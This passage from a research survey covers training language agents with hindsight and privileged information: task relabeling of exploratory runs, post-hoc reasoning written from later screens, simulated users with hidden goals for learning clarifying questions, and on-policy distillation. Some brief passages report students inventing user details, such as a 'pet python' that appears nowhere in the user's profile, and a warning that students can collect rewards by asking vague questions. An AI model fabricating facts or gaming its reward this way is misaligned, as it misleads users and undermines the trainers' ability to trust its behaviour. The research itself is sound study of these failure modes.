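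On τ-Bench, HINT's student took fewer turns than the untrained model and succeeded more often, so it wasn't just skipping steps it needed. HINT also used one attempt per task, compared with GRPO's eight, and about half the computing time on the retail tasks. On those tasks, it beat GRPO by only 1.7 points, over three runs each.

One of the researchers checked 75 of the diagnoses and judged 59% correct, 9% partly correct, and the rest wrong or empty. Some relied on information that emerged only in later turns, the same leak the method should prevent. A bad diagnosis does limited damage because the student never trains on its text. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a student directly on the corrected actions, it reached only 29.1% on the retail tasks.

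### Teachers that see only what happened next

A simpler way to avoid copying is to show the teacher only the consequence of the student's own action. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with SDPO in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, on τ-Bench and on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by writing code to operate simulated apps. For an 8-billion-parameter model, letting the teacher see the consequence raised success from 35.7% to 36.8% on τ-Bench and from 22.6% to 25.0% on AppWorld. When the teacher also saw ground-truth information and whether the attempt had succeeded, success fell to 30.6% and 19.1%, below the untrained model's rates.

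The pattern was the same with a 4-billion-parameter model, but those τ-Bench averages are identical to Liu and colleagues', so they shouldn't count as an independent replication.

Guo and colleagues got much larger gains by also training the student to predict the consequences of its actions. In their method, SELF, the model learns to predict the environment's reply to an action, while a copy that sees the real reply scores the action. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 43.2% on τ-Bench and 35.7% on AppWorld, compared with 39.1% and 32.1% for GRPO, even though SELF used no rewards. On τ-Bench, the smaller model reached 38.7% with both kinds of training, 29.4% without the prediction task, and 20.1% with the prediction task alone. Learning to predict replies also made the teacher better at using them, raising its success rate from 30.1% to 46.7%.

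These students took at most a fraction of a turn fewer than the untrained model, so there is no sign that they cut their interactions short. But showing the teacher an action's consequence can cause problems when the action is a search. The results may contain the fact the student was looking for, and the teacher may again treat the search as unnecessary. Ma and colleagues found that replacing their list of queries with the documents returned by the current search lowered performance by 3.4 points, more than any other change to what the teacher saw. ISA-Distill therefore leaves out the current results when its teacher scores a search.

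## What do agents learn when the task or the reasoning is written afterwards?

An agent that fails at its task has often done something else correctly. If a model then writes a task that matches what the agent did, the failed attempt becomes a usable demonstration. Agents trained on such data have made large gains on new tasks. Adding reasoning to recorded actions is riskier, because the writer already knows the next action and often its result. Few studies have measured this harm directly.

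### From missed shots to language models

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. The paper's algorithm stores each attempt with its original goal and again with a goal the attempt did reach, such as its final state. Giving a finished attempt a task that it happens to fulfil is called hindsight relabeling.

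One test of relabeling gave an agent a string of bits to turn into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. The agent received a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeded. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent almost never succeeds by exploring. Deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

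Language agents are harder to train this way for two reasons. A program can identify which string an episode reached, but a person or a model has to describe what a web agent achieved. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the agent to copy every action in its training data, whereas Q-learning estimates how good each action is and so can learn from a clumsy attempt without copying it.

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought relabeling to language models. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and a script changes the instruction to fit the result, so that a wrong answer is paired with an instruction that in effect asks for one. Accuracy averaged 67.7% on 12 reasoning tasks, compared with 56.2% after training only on right answers. More than half of that difference came from two tasks about tracking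 shuffled objects. The method also needed a loss term that keeps the model's outputs varied. On two of the three tasks tested without it, accuracy was lower than after training only on right answers.

### One run through a website

NNetNav, a method from Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, creates demonstrations by exploring websites. Suppose it explores a site that hosts software projects:

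1. **Explore.** A model acts as a project manager with no particular task. It opens a project called byteblaze, looks at the issues page, goes back, and opens the list of contributors.
2. **Describe.** After every four actions, the model reads a summary of how the pages changed and writes an instruction that fits, such as "Find information about Eric Bailey's contributions to the byteblaze project".
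3. **Filter.** The model judges whether the run fits the instruction. If it does, NNetNav stores the run and continues exploring. If not, it abandons the run.
4. **Correct.** For each page in a stored run, the model sees the instruction, the page and the earlier actions, and writes a new reason and action. On the project page, it might now go straight to the contributors.
5. **Train.** The student learns to produce these reasons and actions from the instruction and what was visible at each step.

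The person's name appears only deep in the site, so a model that saw only the home page couldn't have written this task. It might have written a plausible task that is impossible on this site. In the correction step, the writer doesn't see later pages, so its only hindsight comes from the task. The corrections also cover pages that the explorer reached by a detour, much as DAgger's do.

Training on NNetNav's demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on WebArena, a test on websites modelled on real ones, from 1.0% to 16.3%. A 70-billion-parameter model produced the demonstrations and made extra attempts at each task so that NNetNav could keep the best one. In a smaller experiment comparing ways of collecting the data, students reached 4.2% when a model wrote the tasks before exploring, 6.0% when a model attempted NNetNav's tasks from scratch, and 7.2% with NNetNav's own runs. Finding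 feasible tasks therefore helped, and using the exploratory runs seems to have added a little more.

### Who writes the task?

Other methods differ in what the task writer sees and in whether the agent knew the task when it acted. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) turns an exploratory run into an instruction, has a model carry out that instruction, and then describes the new run. It repeats this until the instruction and the run match, for up to five rounds. Murty and colleagues put the resulting demonstrations in the agent's prompt and did no fine-tuning.

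In *Learn-by-interact*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) start with tasks based on software documentation. After a model attempts a task, they write new instructions for every unbroken sequence of actions in the attempt. An attempt with ten actions contains 55 such sequences. In *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the model that writes the instructions sees only one action and the screens before and after it. It describes that action, then proposes a larger task that might include it. GPT-4o then attempts the larger task from the start.

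AgentTrek takes its tasks from web tutorials, so people have already described what to do. *SynthAgent* (2025) points out that tutorials can be out of date or impossible to follow on a new site.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) have a model explore a site and write a task with hints about what success should look like, such as a new file with a certain name. An agent then attempts the task on a freshly reset site without seeing the hints or the exploration. Only the judge sees the hints, so they affect which runs the student learns from but not what the agent writes in them.

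| Method | What the task writer sees | Whose actions the agent learns from | Filter | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL | A whole run | A model carrying out the written task | A model checks the match | MiniWoB++ (simple web tasks): 46.8% to 61.0% |
| NNetNav | Page changes so far | The explorer's, rewritten for the task | A model checks every four actions | WebArena: 1.0% to 16.3% |
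| Learn-by-Interact | Part of a run | The original attempt's | Every model on a panel must approve | WebArena: 4.7% to 24.2% |
| OS-Genesis | One action, with the screens before and after | GPT-4o's, attempting the task | Better runs appear more often in training | AndroidWorld (phone tasks): 0.9% to 17.4% |
| AgentTrek | A web tutorial | An agent's, attempting the task | A model that reads screens checks success | WebArena: 10.5% after training |
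| Lù and Reddy | An exploration of the site | An agent's, attempting the task | A judge with hints | WebArena: 31.0% to 41.5% |

These scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and test conditions differ. Comparisons within a paper are more useful. A student trained on Su and colleagues' data scored 24.2% on WebArena when the data included the new instructions and 10.2% when it didn't. Part of that difference probably comes from having more and shorter examples. With the same number of training tokens, students trained on stretches of under five steps scored 13.5%, and those trained on stretches of ten or more scored 10.6%. OS-Genesis's closest competitor, which wrote tasks from the opening screen and some examples, scored 9.8% on AndroidWorld.

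Lù and Reddy's student also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on an office platform that was not in its training data, so it learned more than the layout of particular sites. NNetNav's students depended more on the sites they trained on. They scored 16.3% on WebArena after training on its sites and 9.5% after training on live websites.

Newer methods mostly try to improve exploration and how well the task matches the run. *Explorer* (2025), which produced 94,000 runs, refines the task while exploring. *AutoSurfer* (2026) works through a site's menus systematically instead of clicking at random. SynthAgent corrects tasks that don't fit the pages the agent finds.

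### Reusing failed runs

Ding (2026) tested relabeling in *AgentHER* on failed runs that developers would normally throw away. For example, an agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit has failed its task but made a correct comparison. Ding's system discards runs with serious reasoning errors, lists what each remaining run achieved, and has one model write a task to fit. A second model usually has to agree that the run fulfils the task. This check reduced the share of labels that human raters judged wrong from 5.9% to 2.9%.

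The WebArena data contained 500 successful runs and 3,000 failures, and the system could relabel about 70% of the failures with tasks that fit them. Students trained with the relabeled failures scored 7.6 to 8.7 points higher on new tasks than students trained only on successes, and 12 to 13 points higher than students trained on the same failures with the original tasks. Training on failures with their original tasks was therefore worse than leaving them out, and telling students that those attempts had failed recovered less than one point.

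Ding did not compare relabeling with adding about 2,000 successful runs, which might have worked better still. But relabeling is much cheaper, at about $3 for 3,000 runs.

Changing only the task can leave traces of the old one. If the agent wrote in its notes that it must stay under $30 and the new task has no price limit, the student learns from an example in which the agent invents a requirement. NNetNav avoids this by rewriting the reasons as well as the actions.

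### Tasks achieved by accident

Relabeling makes every run a success at something, including runs that succeeded by luck. If π is the explorer's policy and *g* is the task that a run turns out to fulfil, a student that imitates the relabeled runs learns

$$P(a \mid h, g) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)\,P(g \mid h, a)}{P(g \mid h)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule again, as in STaR. The student favours actions that lead to *g*, but also actions that the explorer took often. Suppose an explorer clicks a banner 90% of the time and uses the search box 10% of the time. The banner leads to a certain product in 10% of runs, and the search box in 80%. The relabeled runs for that product then contain 9 banner clicks for every 8 searches. A student trained on these runs would click the banner 53% of the time and find the product 43% of the time. That is better than the explorer's 17%, but below the 80% it could reach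 by always searching.

If this student then explores in the same way and trains on the new runs, its share of banner clicks falls to 12%, so repeating the process can reduce the bias. Ding found that gains grew over four rounds of training and collecting new runs, though this doesn't show that the same mechanism was responsible.

*ARCHER* (2018) relates this kind of problem to hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome was once they know it happened. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), researchers rewrote tasks to match what an agent had done in failed runs, then had the agent try the new tasks. It succeeded only about half the time, which shows how unreliable an accidental success can be.

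The explorer's habits also determine which tasks the student practises. Every flight-booking demonstration from BAGEL was for a flight in December, while the test flights were spread more evenly over the year. A filter that checks whether each run matches its task can't fix this, because the December runs do match their tasks.

Another bias comes from tasks that describe the steps instead of the goal. Someone who has watched the byteblaze run might write "Open the project, then click Contributors", while a real user would only ask about Eric Bailey. A student given the first version can practise finding buttons but not deciding which ones to use. Su and colleagues write both an instruction that summarizes the steps and one that states their purpose. The advantage of short stretches suggests that practice on small steps is useful, but that experiment varied the length of the runs, not the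 kind of instruction.

BAGEL, OS-Genesis, and Lù and Reddy remove hindsight from the actions by having an agent attempt the written task from the beginning. The attempt will still be easier if the task description reveals the steps.

### Adding reasons to recorded actions

Recordings of people using phones and computers show their actions but usually not their reasons. Developers often have a model write the missing reasons, which can easily become post-hoc rationales.

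The best evidence for an action often appears only after it. *The Next Screenshot Knows* explains that several menu entries can look plausible until someone opens the right one. Suppose a user opens "Connected devices" and finds an option for casting video to a television. A writer that sees both screens might explain, "I'll open Connected devices because it contains the casting option," which the user could only have guessed beforehand. A student trained on many such reasons may learn to describe the contents of menus it hasn't opened.

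Instructions sometimes encourage the writer of the reasoning to use hindsight. In *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), which turns screen recordings into training data, the writer normally sees the screens before and after each action. The instructions tell the writer to produce a first-person thought that includes a summary of what is likely to change between the two screens.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep the future out of the text:

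- **Telling the writer not to use it.** *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives GPT-4.1 the recorded action as a guide but forbids it to cite that action as a justification. Similar instructions to hide an answer did little in the experiments of Peng and colleagues.
- **Withholding later screens.** In *ANCHOR* (2026), the writer sees screenshots only up to the current step and proposes several possible actions, each with a reason.
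- **Withholding the action.** In *UI-TARS* (2025), an early version of the model repeatedly generates a thought and an action without seeing the recorded action. The researchers keep a thought only if its action matches the recording.
- **Separating the roles.** *IdeaTrail* (2026) creates records of how a research proposal might have developed. An adviser sees the finished proposal and checks the direction, while another model writes the steps in chronological order.

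The UI-TARS method is the most convincing of these, because the thought comes before the choice of action. It is essentially STaR without the hint, so the hardest steps are the least likely to get a thought. UI-TARS still uses these steps, because it also trains on the recorded actions without thoughts. A thought can be bad even when its action matches the recorded one, especially if there are few actions to choose from.

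A method can also leave the recorded text unchanged. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a model the result of an action and has it rescore the agent's original response. As with HINT, the student therefore never trains on a sentence written with knowledge of the future.

Software agents trained on patch-guided runs solved fewer issues without the evidence check, which is the best evidence that unsupported text does harm. *WebShaper* (2025) applies a related check to search agents, discarding runs in which the agent guesses what a tool will return.

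Text written after the answer is known may still hint at it once the most obvious clues are removed. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined tests for medical agents that use patient descriptions written after the diagnosis was known. Filtering out the names of diagnoses left most of the extra diagnostic information in place, and replacing the names with a placeholder gave text classifiers a new clue. The audit couldn't determine how much of this information was hindsight and how much a doctor could have learned by questioning the patient. It covered tests, not training data, but a filter that removes only named facts could also miss subtler hints in agents' reasons.

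### Missing dead ends and recoveries

A finished product rarely shows what its makers tried and abandoned. IdeaTrail warns that a model asked to reconstruct the work from the result will produce unnatural searches and overly linear reasoning. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) takes this approach with software, generating both an agent's tool calls and their results from a completed code repository. These generated results may differ from what the tools would have returned.

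Filtering for success has a similar effect, because it favours runs without mistakes. Some methods also clean up the runs they keep. SynthAgent, for example, removes steps in which the agent wandered. The student then doesn't learn to copy those pointless steps, but it may get little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. NNetNav's students still repeated themselves and took unnecessary steps even though their training data included detours, so leaving mistakes in the data is evidently not enough to teach a student to avoid them.

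The evidence for filtering out wrong demonstrations is stronger. When Murty and colleagues removed BAGEL demonstrations that did not achieve their stated tasks, the agent's score rose by another 7 points. In Ding's tests, requiring a second, different model to agree added 0.8 to 1.6 points over using one judge. Lù and Reddy found that a weaker teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, produced more training steps than Gemini 3 Pro but a much worse student.

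Sun and colleagues argue against discarding every incomplete run, because such runs may still contain useful exploration. OS-Genesis scores runs from 1 to 5 and samples them in proportion to their scores, so a run scored 5 appears five times as often as one scored 1. This keeps some failures in the data but, unlike relabeling, doesn't correct their task descriptions.

A more direct approach is to add examples of recovering from mistakes. *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) inserts randomly chosen actions into an agent's runs and has a second model write a reason for each. In one shopping task, the trained agent bought the first product it found and earned two-thirds of the full reward. In the run with inserted actions, it opened the same product but went back to look at others. The second model wrote the reason for going back after the action was chosen, but the run still shows the student how to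 reconsider a choice, which the original run did not.

*GUI-Reflection* (2025) creates examples of what to do after a wrong action on a screen. The writer sees an expert's analysis of the mistake and writes the thought that should lead to the next step. This gives the student practice in situations that don't occur in successful runs, but the thought may mention a mistake that the student could not have noticed from the screen.

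## Can simulated users with hidden wishes teach a model to ask questions?

Models that practise with simulated users learn to ask more useful questions, and some of the gains carry over to real people. The models are worse at deciding whether to ask at all. Simulated users are also more cooperative than people, so models tend to do better with them than in real use.

A teacher that already knows a user's wishes has no reason to ask about them, just as the teacher in the drawer game never reads the note. With a simulated user, the hidden information goes to a model that plays the user, with a profile or a full description of the task in its prompt. The student sees only a short request and can get the rest only by asking. Its reward depends on how well the final result fits the hidden description, and no teacher shows it how to act as if it already knew the user's wishes.

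### When a question is worth its cost

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it allows in the final result. If *a* is the question, *o* the user's answer, *y* the result the assistant delivers and *U* its worth to this user, then

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h, a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h].$$

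The first term is the assistant's expected value if it asks and then takes the best action given the answer, and the second is its expected value if it acts now.

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, and 30% of the people who ask this are vegetarian. A meat recipe is worth 1 to a meat eater and 0 to a vegetarian. A vegetarian recipe is worth 1 to a vegetarian and 0.6 to a meat eater. If the assistant doesn't ask which the user is, the meat recipe has an expected value of 0.70 and the vegetarian one has an expected value of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the assistant asks, it can always give the right recipe, which is worth 1. Asking therefore adds 0.28, and it is worthwhile if the effort of reading and answering the question takes away less than that.

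Whether a question is worth asking depends on the users. If only 5% of them are vegetarian, the meat recipe is already worth 0.95, and a question with a penalty of 0.1 is no longer worth asking. If half of the users ignore the question, its value in the original example falls to 0.14. Asking what colour the plates are is worth nothing, however uncertain the answer, because no answer would change the recipe. By the same calculation, the note in the drawer game has a value of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.1. The formula assumes that the assistant acts right after one answer, so it undervalues a question that mainly helps the assistant ask a better one next.

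### STaR-GATE

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) applied the STaR loop to questions instead of rationales. It used 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and 110 invented user profiles.

1. An oracle, GPT-4, reads a profile and a request and writes an answer tailored to that user.
2. A questioner, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, sees the request but not the profile. It has ten conversations with a role-player, the larger model Mixtral, which does see the profile. Each conversation has up to three rounds of questions.
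3. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the oracle's answer most probable, as measured by the original questioner.
4. The current questioner writes its own answer, using only what came up in that conversation.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original questioner on the selected questions and its own answer, leaving the role-player's replies out of the loss. They then repeat the process with the new questioner.

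The oracle's answer helps select the questions, but the student never trains on that answer. When Andukuri and colleagues did train the model on the oracle's answers, it began to invent facts about users. One test user was Zara, an astrophysicist preparing for an interview. The model called her a writer and suggested that she practise with her "pet python, Nimbus", though neither detail was in her profile or the conversation. Like other students that imitate informed teachers, it had learned to state details it couldn't see.

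Leaving answers out of the training data caused a different problem, because the model forgot how to answer. After Zara replied to its first question, it asked her several more instead of giving advice. Training on the model's own answers avoids both problems, since the model still practises answering but without access to anything the user hasn't said. The researchers call this regularization because it also keeps the model's answers close to those of the previous round.

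After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of new tasks. The figure was 65% with a different role-player and at most 62% with a third. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Better questions seem to account for only a small part of the gain. When the original model wrote answers from the trained model's conversations, those answers won only 57% of the time after two rounds and 50% after three. The trained model had also learned to make better use of what users told it.

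### Credit from later turns

Developers often train assistants on people's preferences between two replies. People usually prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even if the answer rests on a wrong guess about what the user meant. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that this is why models so rarely ask. Their method instead scores each reply by the conversation that follows it.

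Suppose four people type the same question but each expect a different answer. A direct answer can satisfy at most one of them, so it scores at most 25%. If a clarifying question lets the model satisfy three, that question scores 75%. When the two tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

The test used factual questions, some with several valid interpretations. The scores are F1, which penalizes both wrong answers and missing ones. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

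| Behaviour and training | Model turns | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, fine-tuned on example questions | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on ratings of the question alone | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, then trained on outcomes | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on outcomes | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

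Training on outcomes raised the score by five points, while training on ratings of the question alone didn't help. But asking for clarification also helped when the original question was clear, possibly because the simulated user sees the expected answer as well as the intended meaning. Zhang and colleagues counted any reply that contained the answer as a failure, but a reply can still give hints that a person who didn't know the answer couldn't give.

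The model that could choose whether to ask a question or answer directly lost more than half of the gain from asking. With Llama 2, the model's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognizing when its direct answer would be right (61.9% vs. 55.4%), which may be the more useful skill.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. Their reward for a response *m* is the average reward of the conversations that could follow it:

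$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

Here *g* is the user's hidden goal and *f* is a continuation in which GPT-4o-mini plays the user. The reward *R* combines task success with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. One response immediately writes code that assumes the user wants lower-case text with common words removed. The other asks about these choices first. Both score zero on immediate task success, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the score takes the next two turns into account, the question scores far higher, because the user's reply leads to code that passes every test.

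These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, again with simulated users:

| Model | Document similarity to the target (BLEU) | Code passing its tests | Mathematics accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

CollabLLM's gains over telling the model to ask questions are modest, and in mathematics the gain is eight problems out of 200. But CollabLLM also wrote less per conversation than either alternative on all three tasks, so it did not gain accuracy by writing more.

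Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. People also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the model told to ask questions. One participant said that model "asked me the same questions over and over", but a CollabLLM user also complained of having to repeat information.

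### Rewards for recovered details

M R and colleagues' own experiment makes it easy to see whether a model's questions helped. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. A simulated user kept the full description and answered only what the student, Qwen3-8B, asked. The student then wrote a new description, and its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

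With one question for each missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, it was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the student had learned to get information from the user rather than to guess better.

M R and colleagues also ran a study in which 76 people each looked at a picture and tried to get the assistant to reproduce it. Participants could stop answering questions whenever they liked. The trained assistant produced closer matches than the untrained one, even though people answered fewer of its questions (2.81 per picture, compared with 4.90) and finished sooner (after 440 seconds on average, compared with 534). But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more text overall. The task was also easier than many real ones, because participants had the picture they wanted in front of them.

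In customer service, a wrong guess can trigger an action that is hard to undo. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent. The reward for a question is the change it causes in the average log-probability of the user's true goal, *g*:

$$R = \frac{1}{|g|}\Big[\log p(g \mid h, a, o) - \log p(g \mid h)\Big].$$

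If the typical probability of each token in the goal rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. Asking nothing earns zero. The reward measures how much an answer reveals about the goal, which can differ from how much it improves the result. It also includes no penalty for taking up the user's time, so even a slightly informative question scores better than none.

With a trained 1.7-billion-parameter questioner, the agent's success rate on τ-Bench averaged 17.8%, compared with 15.4% without a questioner and 14.9% with an untrained one. The trained questioner was more selective, asking 1.3 questions per task while the untrained one asked 4.2. The gain in success is about two tasks in each of the two test sets.

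One comparison suggests that such differences may not be reliable. Deng and colleagues report that success fell five percentage points, to 12.8%, when they removed the second term from the reward. But their training method compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, and the second term is the same for all of them, so removing it should make almost no difference. The drop may come from variation between training runs or from an implementation detail.

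### Questions about software

Coding agents do much worse when requests are incomplete. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information such as error messages from reports of real software issues. The share of issues that an agent solved fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

They then let a separate model question a simulated user before the agent began. GPT-5 played the user and could see the complete report. They found that many questions were about things a typical user couldn't know, such as the internal state of a cache manager, and others were so general that the answer was of little use. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions that were about important information, could be answered from the complete report, and didn't repeat one another. With this model's help, the agent solved 36.8% of the issues, matching the result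 with GPT-5's questions. The trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue, while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

The complete report only approximates what a user knows. Some users could answer questions that the report doesn't cover, and others would struggle to find the error message it contains.

Other work studies whether agents notice missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models had trouble telling incomplete issue reports from complete ones, although interaction improved their performance on incomplete ones by up to 74%. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents complete and incomplete versions of the same task and counts requests for clarification in each, which can distinguish agents that ask when they need to from those that ask all the time. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent first inspects a client's existing code and files, and its instructions discourage it from opening with a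 generic questionnaire.

### Asking too much or too little

CollabLLM shows that training a model to ask questions can also make it ask needless ones. After training on coding tasks, the model was tested on clear and ambiguous questions about a text. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. But it answered 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%.

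Whether this is an improvement depends on how many requests are ambiguous. If 10 requests in 100 are ambiguous, the trained model asks about 5 useful questions and 25 needless ones, while the original asks about 2 useful and 9 needless ones. That is about four or five additional needless questions for each additional useful one. If half of the requests are ambiguous, the trained model asks about one additional needless question for every two additional useful ones.

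Extra questions can also make the result worse. Before training their own model, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents' success often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. Irrelevant answers take up space in the agent's prompt and can distract it. Some systems try to block extra questions during training. *IntentRL* (2026) trains a model to ask questions before writing a research report. Its simulated user checks each question for repetition and relevance, and the conversation ends after at most nine rounds.

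Models can also stop asking questions too early. When M R and colleagues let their students decide when to stop, the students usually asked fewer questions than there were missing details, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of those details. This is probably because training fixed the number of questions in advance, so the students never practised deciding when to stop. Training with a simulated user who might lose patience didn't solve the problem. When tested with impatient users, the student trained this way recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the student trained with patient users.

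### How realistic are simulated users?

Deng and colleagues warn that if a simulated user is too helpful and reveals its goal in response to any vague question, the student learns to collect the reward by asking vague questions. They therefore used a strict user that gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. But a person might well volunteer something important, so a student trained with a strict user may learn to ask for things that people would have told it anyway.

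*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how simulated users differ from people. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 τ-Bench tasks, and then 31 models did so in the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

The simulated customers tended to give names, order numbers and other details at the start, so the agent had less to ask about. They were also more polite and more uniform than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of messages were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulated customers rarely got angry when the agent made a mistake. On an overall index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. A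 prompt that described how people behave made some habits more realistic but lowered one model's index from 70.9 to 64.6. The human customers were following a script, so this comparison can't show how people with their own wishes would behave.

These differences also affect training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users and tested three versions with 283 people. When the simulated user was a model that had only been told to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulated user had been trained on real people's messages to chatbots, they preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

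The first assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the simulated user it trained with, but it reached only 72.9 with the more realistic user. The assistant that had trained with the more realistic user scored 82.5 with that user. Testing a student with an unfamiliar simulated user is therefore an easy way to catch this problem before a study with people. Using a larger model for the user trained on real messages brought a significant gain, but using one for the role-playing user did not.

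This experiment rewarded the general quality of a conversation, so it provides little evidence about asking questions in particular. CollabLLM and M R and colleagues' assistant both learned from simulated users and still helped real people. Answering questions about a picture may require less realism than behaving like a person throughout a long conversation.

Training on human messages doesn't guarantee a realistic simulated user, either. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, four models designed to imitate people scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the similarity index. The researchers think these models had trouble following τ-Bench's complex instructions, which give each customer a detailed task. Suh and colleagues used more open-ended conversations, where such instructions matter less.

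Records of conversations show what people wrote but usually not what they wanted. *MIMESIS* (2026) therefore trains simulated users partly on people's reports of why they sent each message and how they reacted to the assistant's replies.

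## What do corrections on the student's own attempts fix, and what repairs the rest?

Training a student on its own attempts prepares it for situations it would never meet in a teacher's demonstrations, but it doesn't stop the teacher's advice from depending on facts the student lacks. Repairs for this problem limit what the teacher sees, which attempts it scores, or how much its scores can change the student. Several have added a few points of accuracy, but most of the evidence comes from mathematics and other questions with a single correct answer.

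### Whose history and whose action?

In an agent's training example, the history so far and the current action can come from different models. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, varied the source of each separately. Their teacher was a frozen copy of the student with a guide to the type of task in its prompt. The guides contained general strategies, such as heating an object before delivering it, and common mistakes, but not object locations or answers. A student could in principle absorb this guidance, so the experiment mostly isolates the first problem.

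In every condition, the student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. These are the success rates for Qwen3-8B, with thinking off:

| History | Action | ToolQA (questions that need tools) | OfficeBench (office tasks) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 17.2% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Teacher's | Teacher's | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
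| Student's | Teacher's | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher's | Student's | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student's | Student's | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

Training on the student's histories with the teacher's actions, as DAgger and LEAP do, worked best in 10 of 12 comparisons across three models. It beat training on fully teacher-written examples by about two points on average. Fully student-written examples, as in OPSD, did worst in all 12, so more on-policy training isn't always better.

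Student histories are useful because they contain mistakes. Between 83% and 85% of them included an uncorrected error, compared with 14–19% of teacher histories. But a teacher that has to continue a bad action is less able to correct it. When the 8-billion-parameter teacher wrote the whole action, an AI judge rated 80.2% of its actions appropriate. This fell to 70.7% when the teacher had to keep the student's reasoning, and to 56.2% when it also had to keep the first half of the student's command.

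Gao and colleagues then restarted the trained 14-billion-parameter students from the same failed histories. Those trained on student histories with teacher actions corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks.

Fully student-written examples still helped when mixed with the other kinds. With the 14-billion-parameter model, an equal mix of all four kinds beat the best single kind by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The best schedule used most of the fully teacher-written examples in the first half of training and most of the fully student-written ones in the second. Each condition had one trained student per model, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

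### What on-policy training leaves unsolved

On-policy training changes which situations the student practises, but the teacher still has the hidden information.

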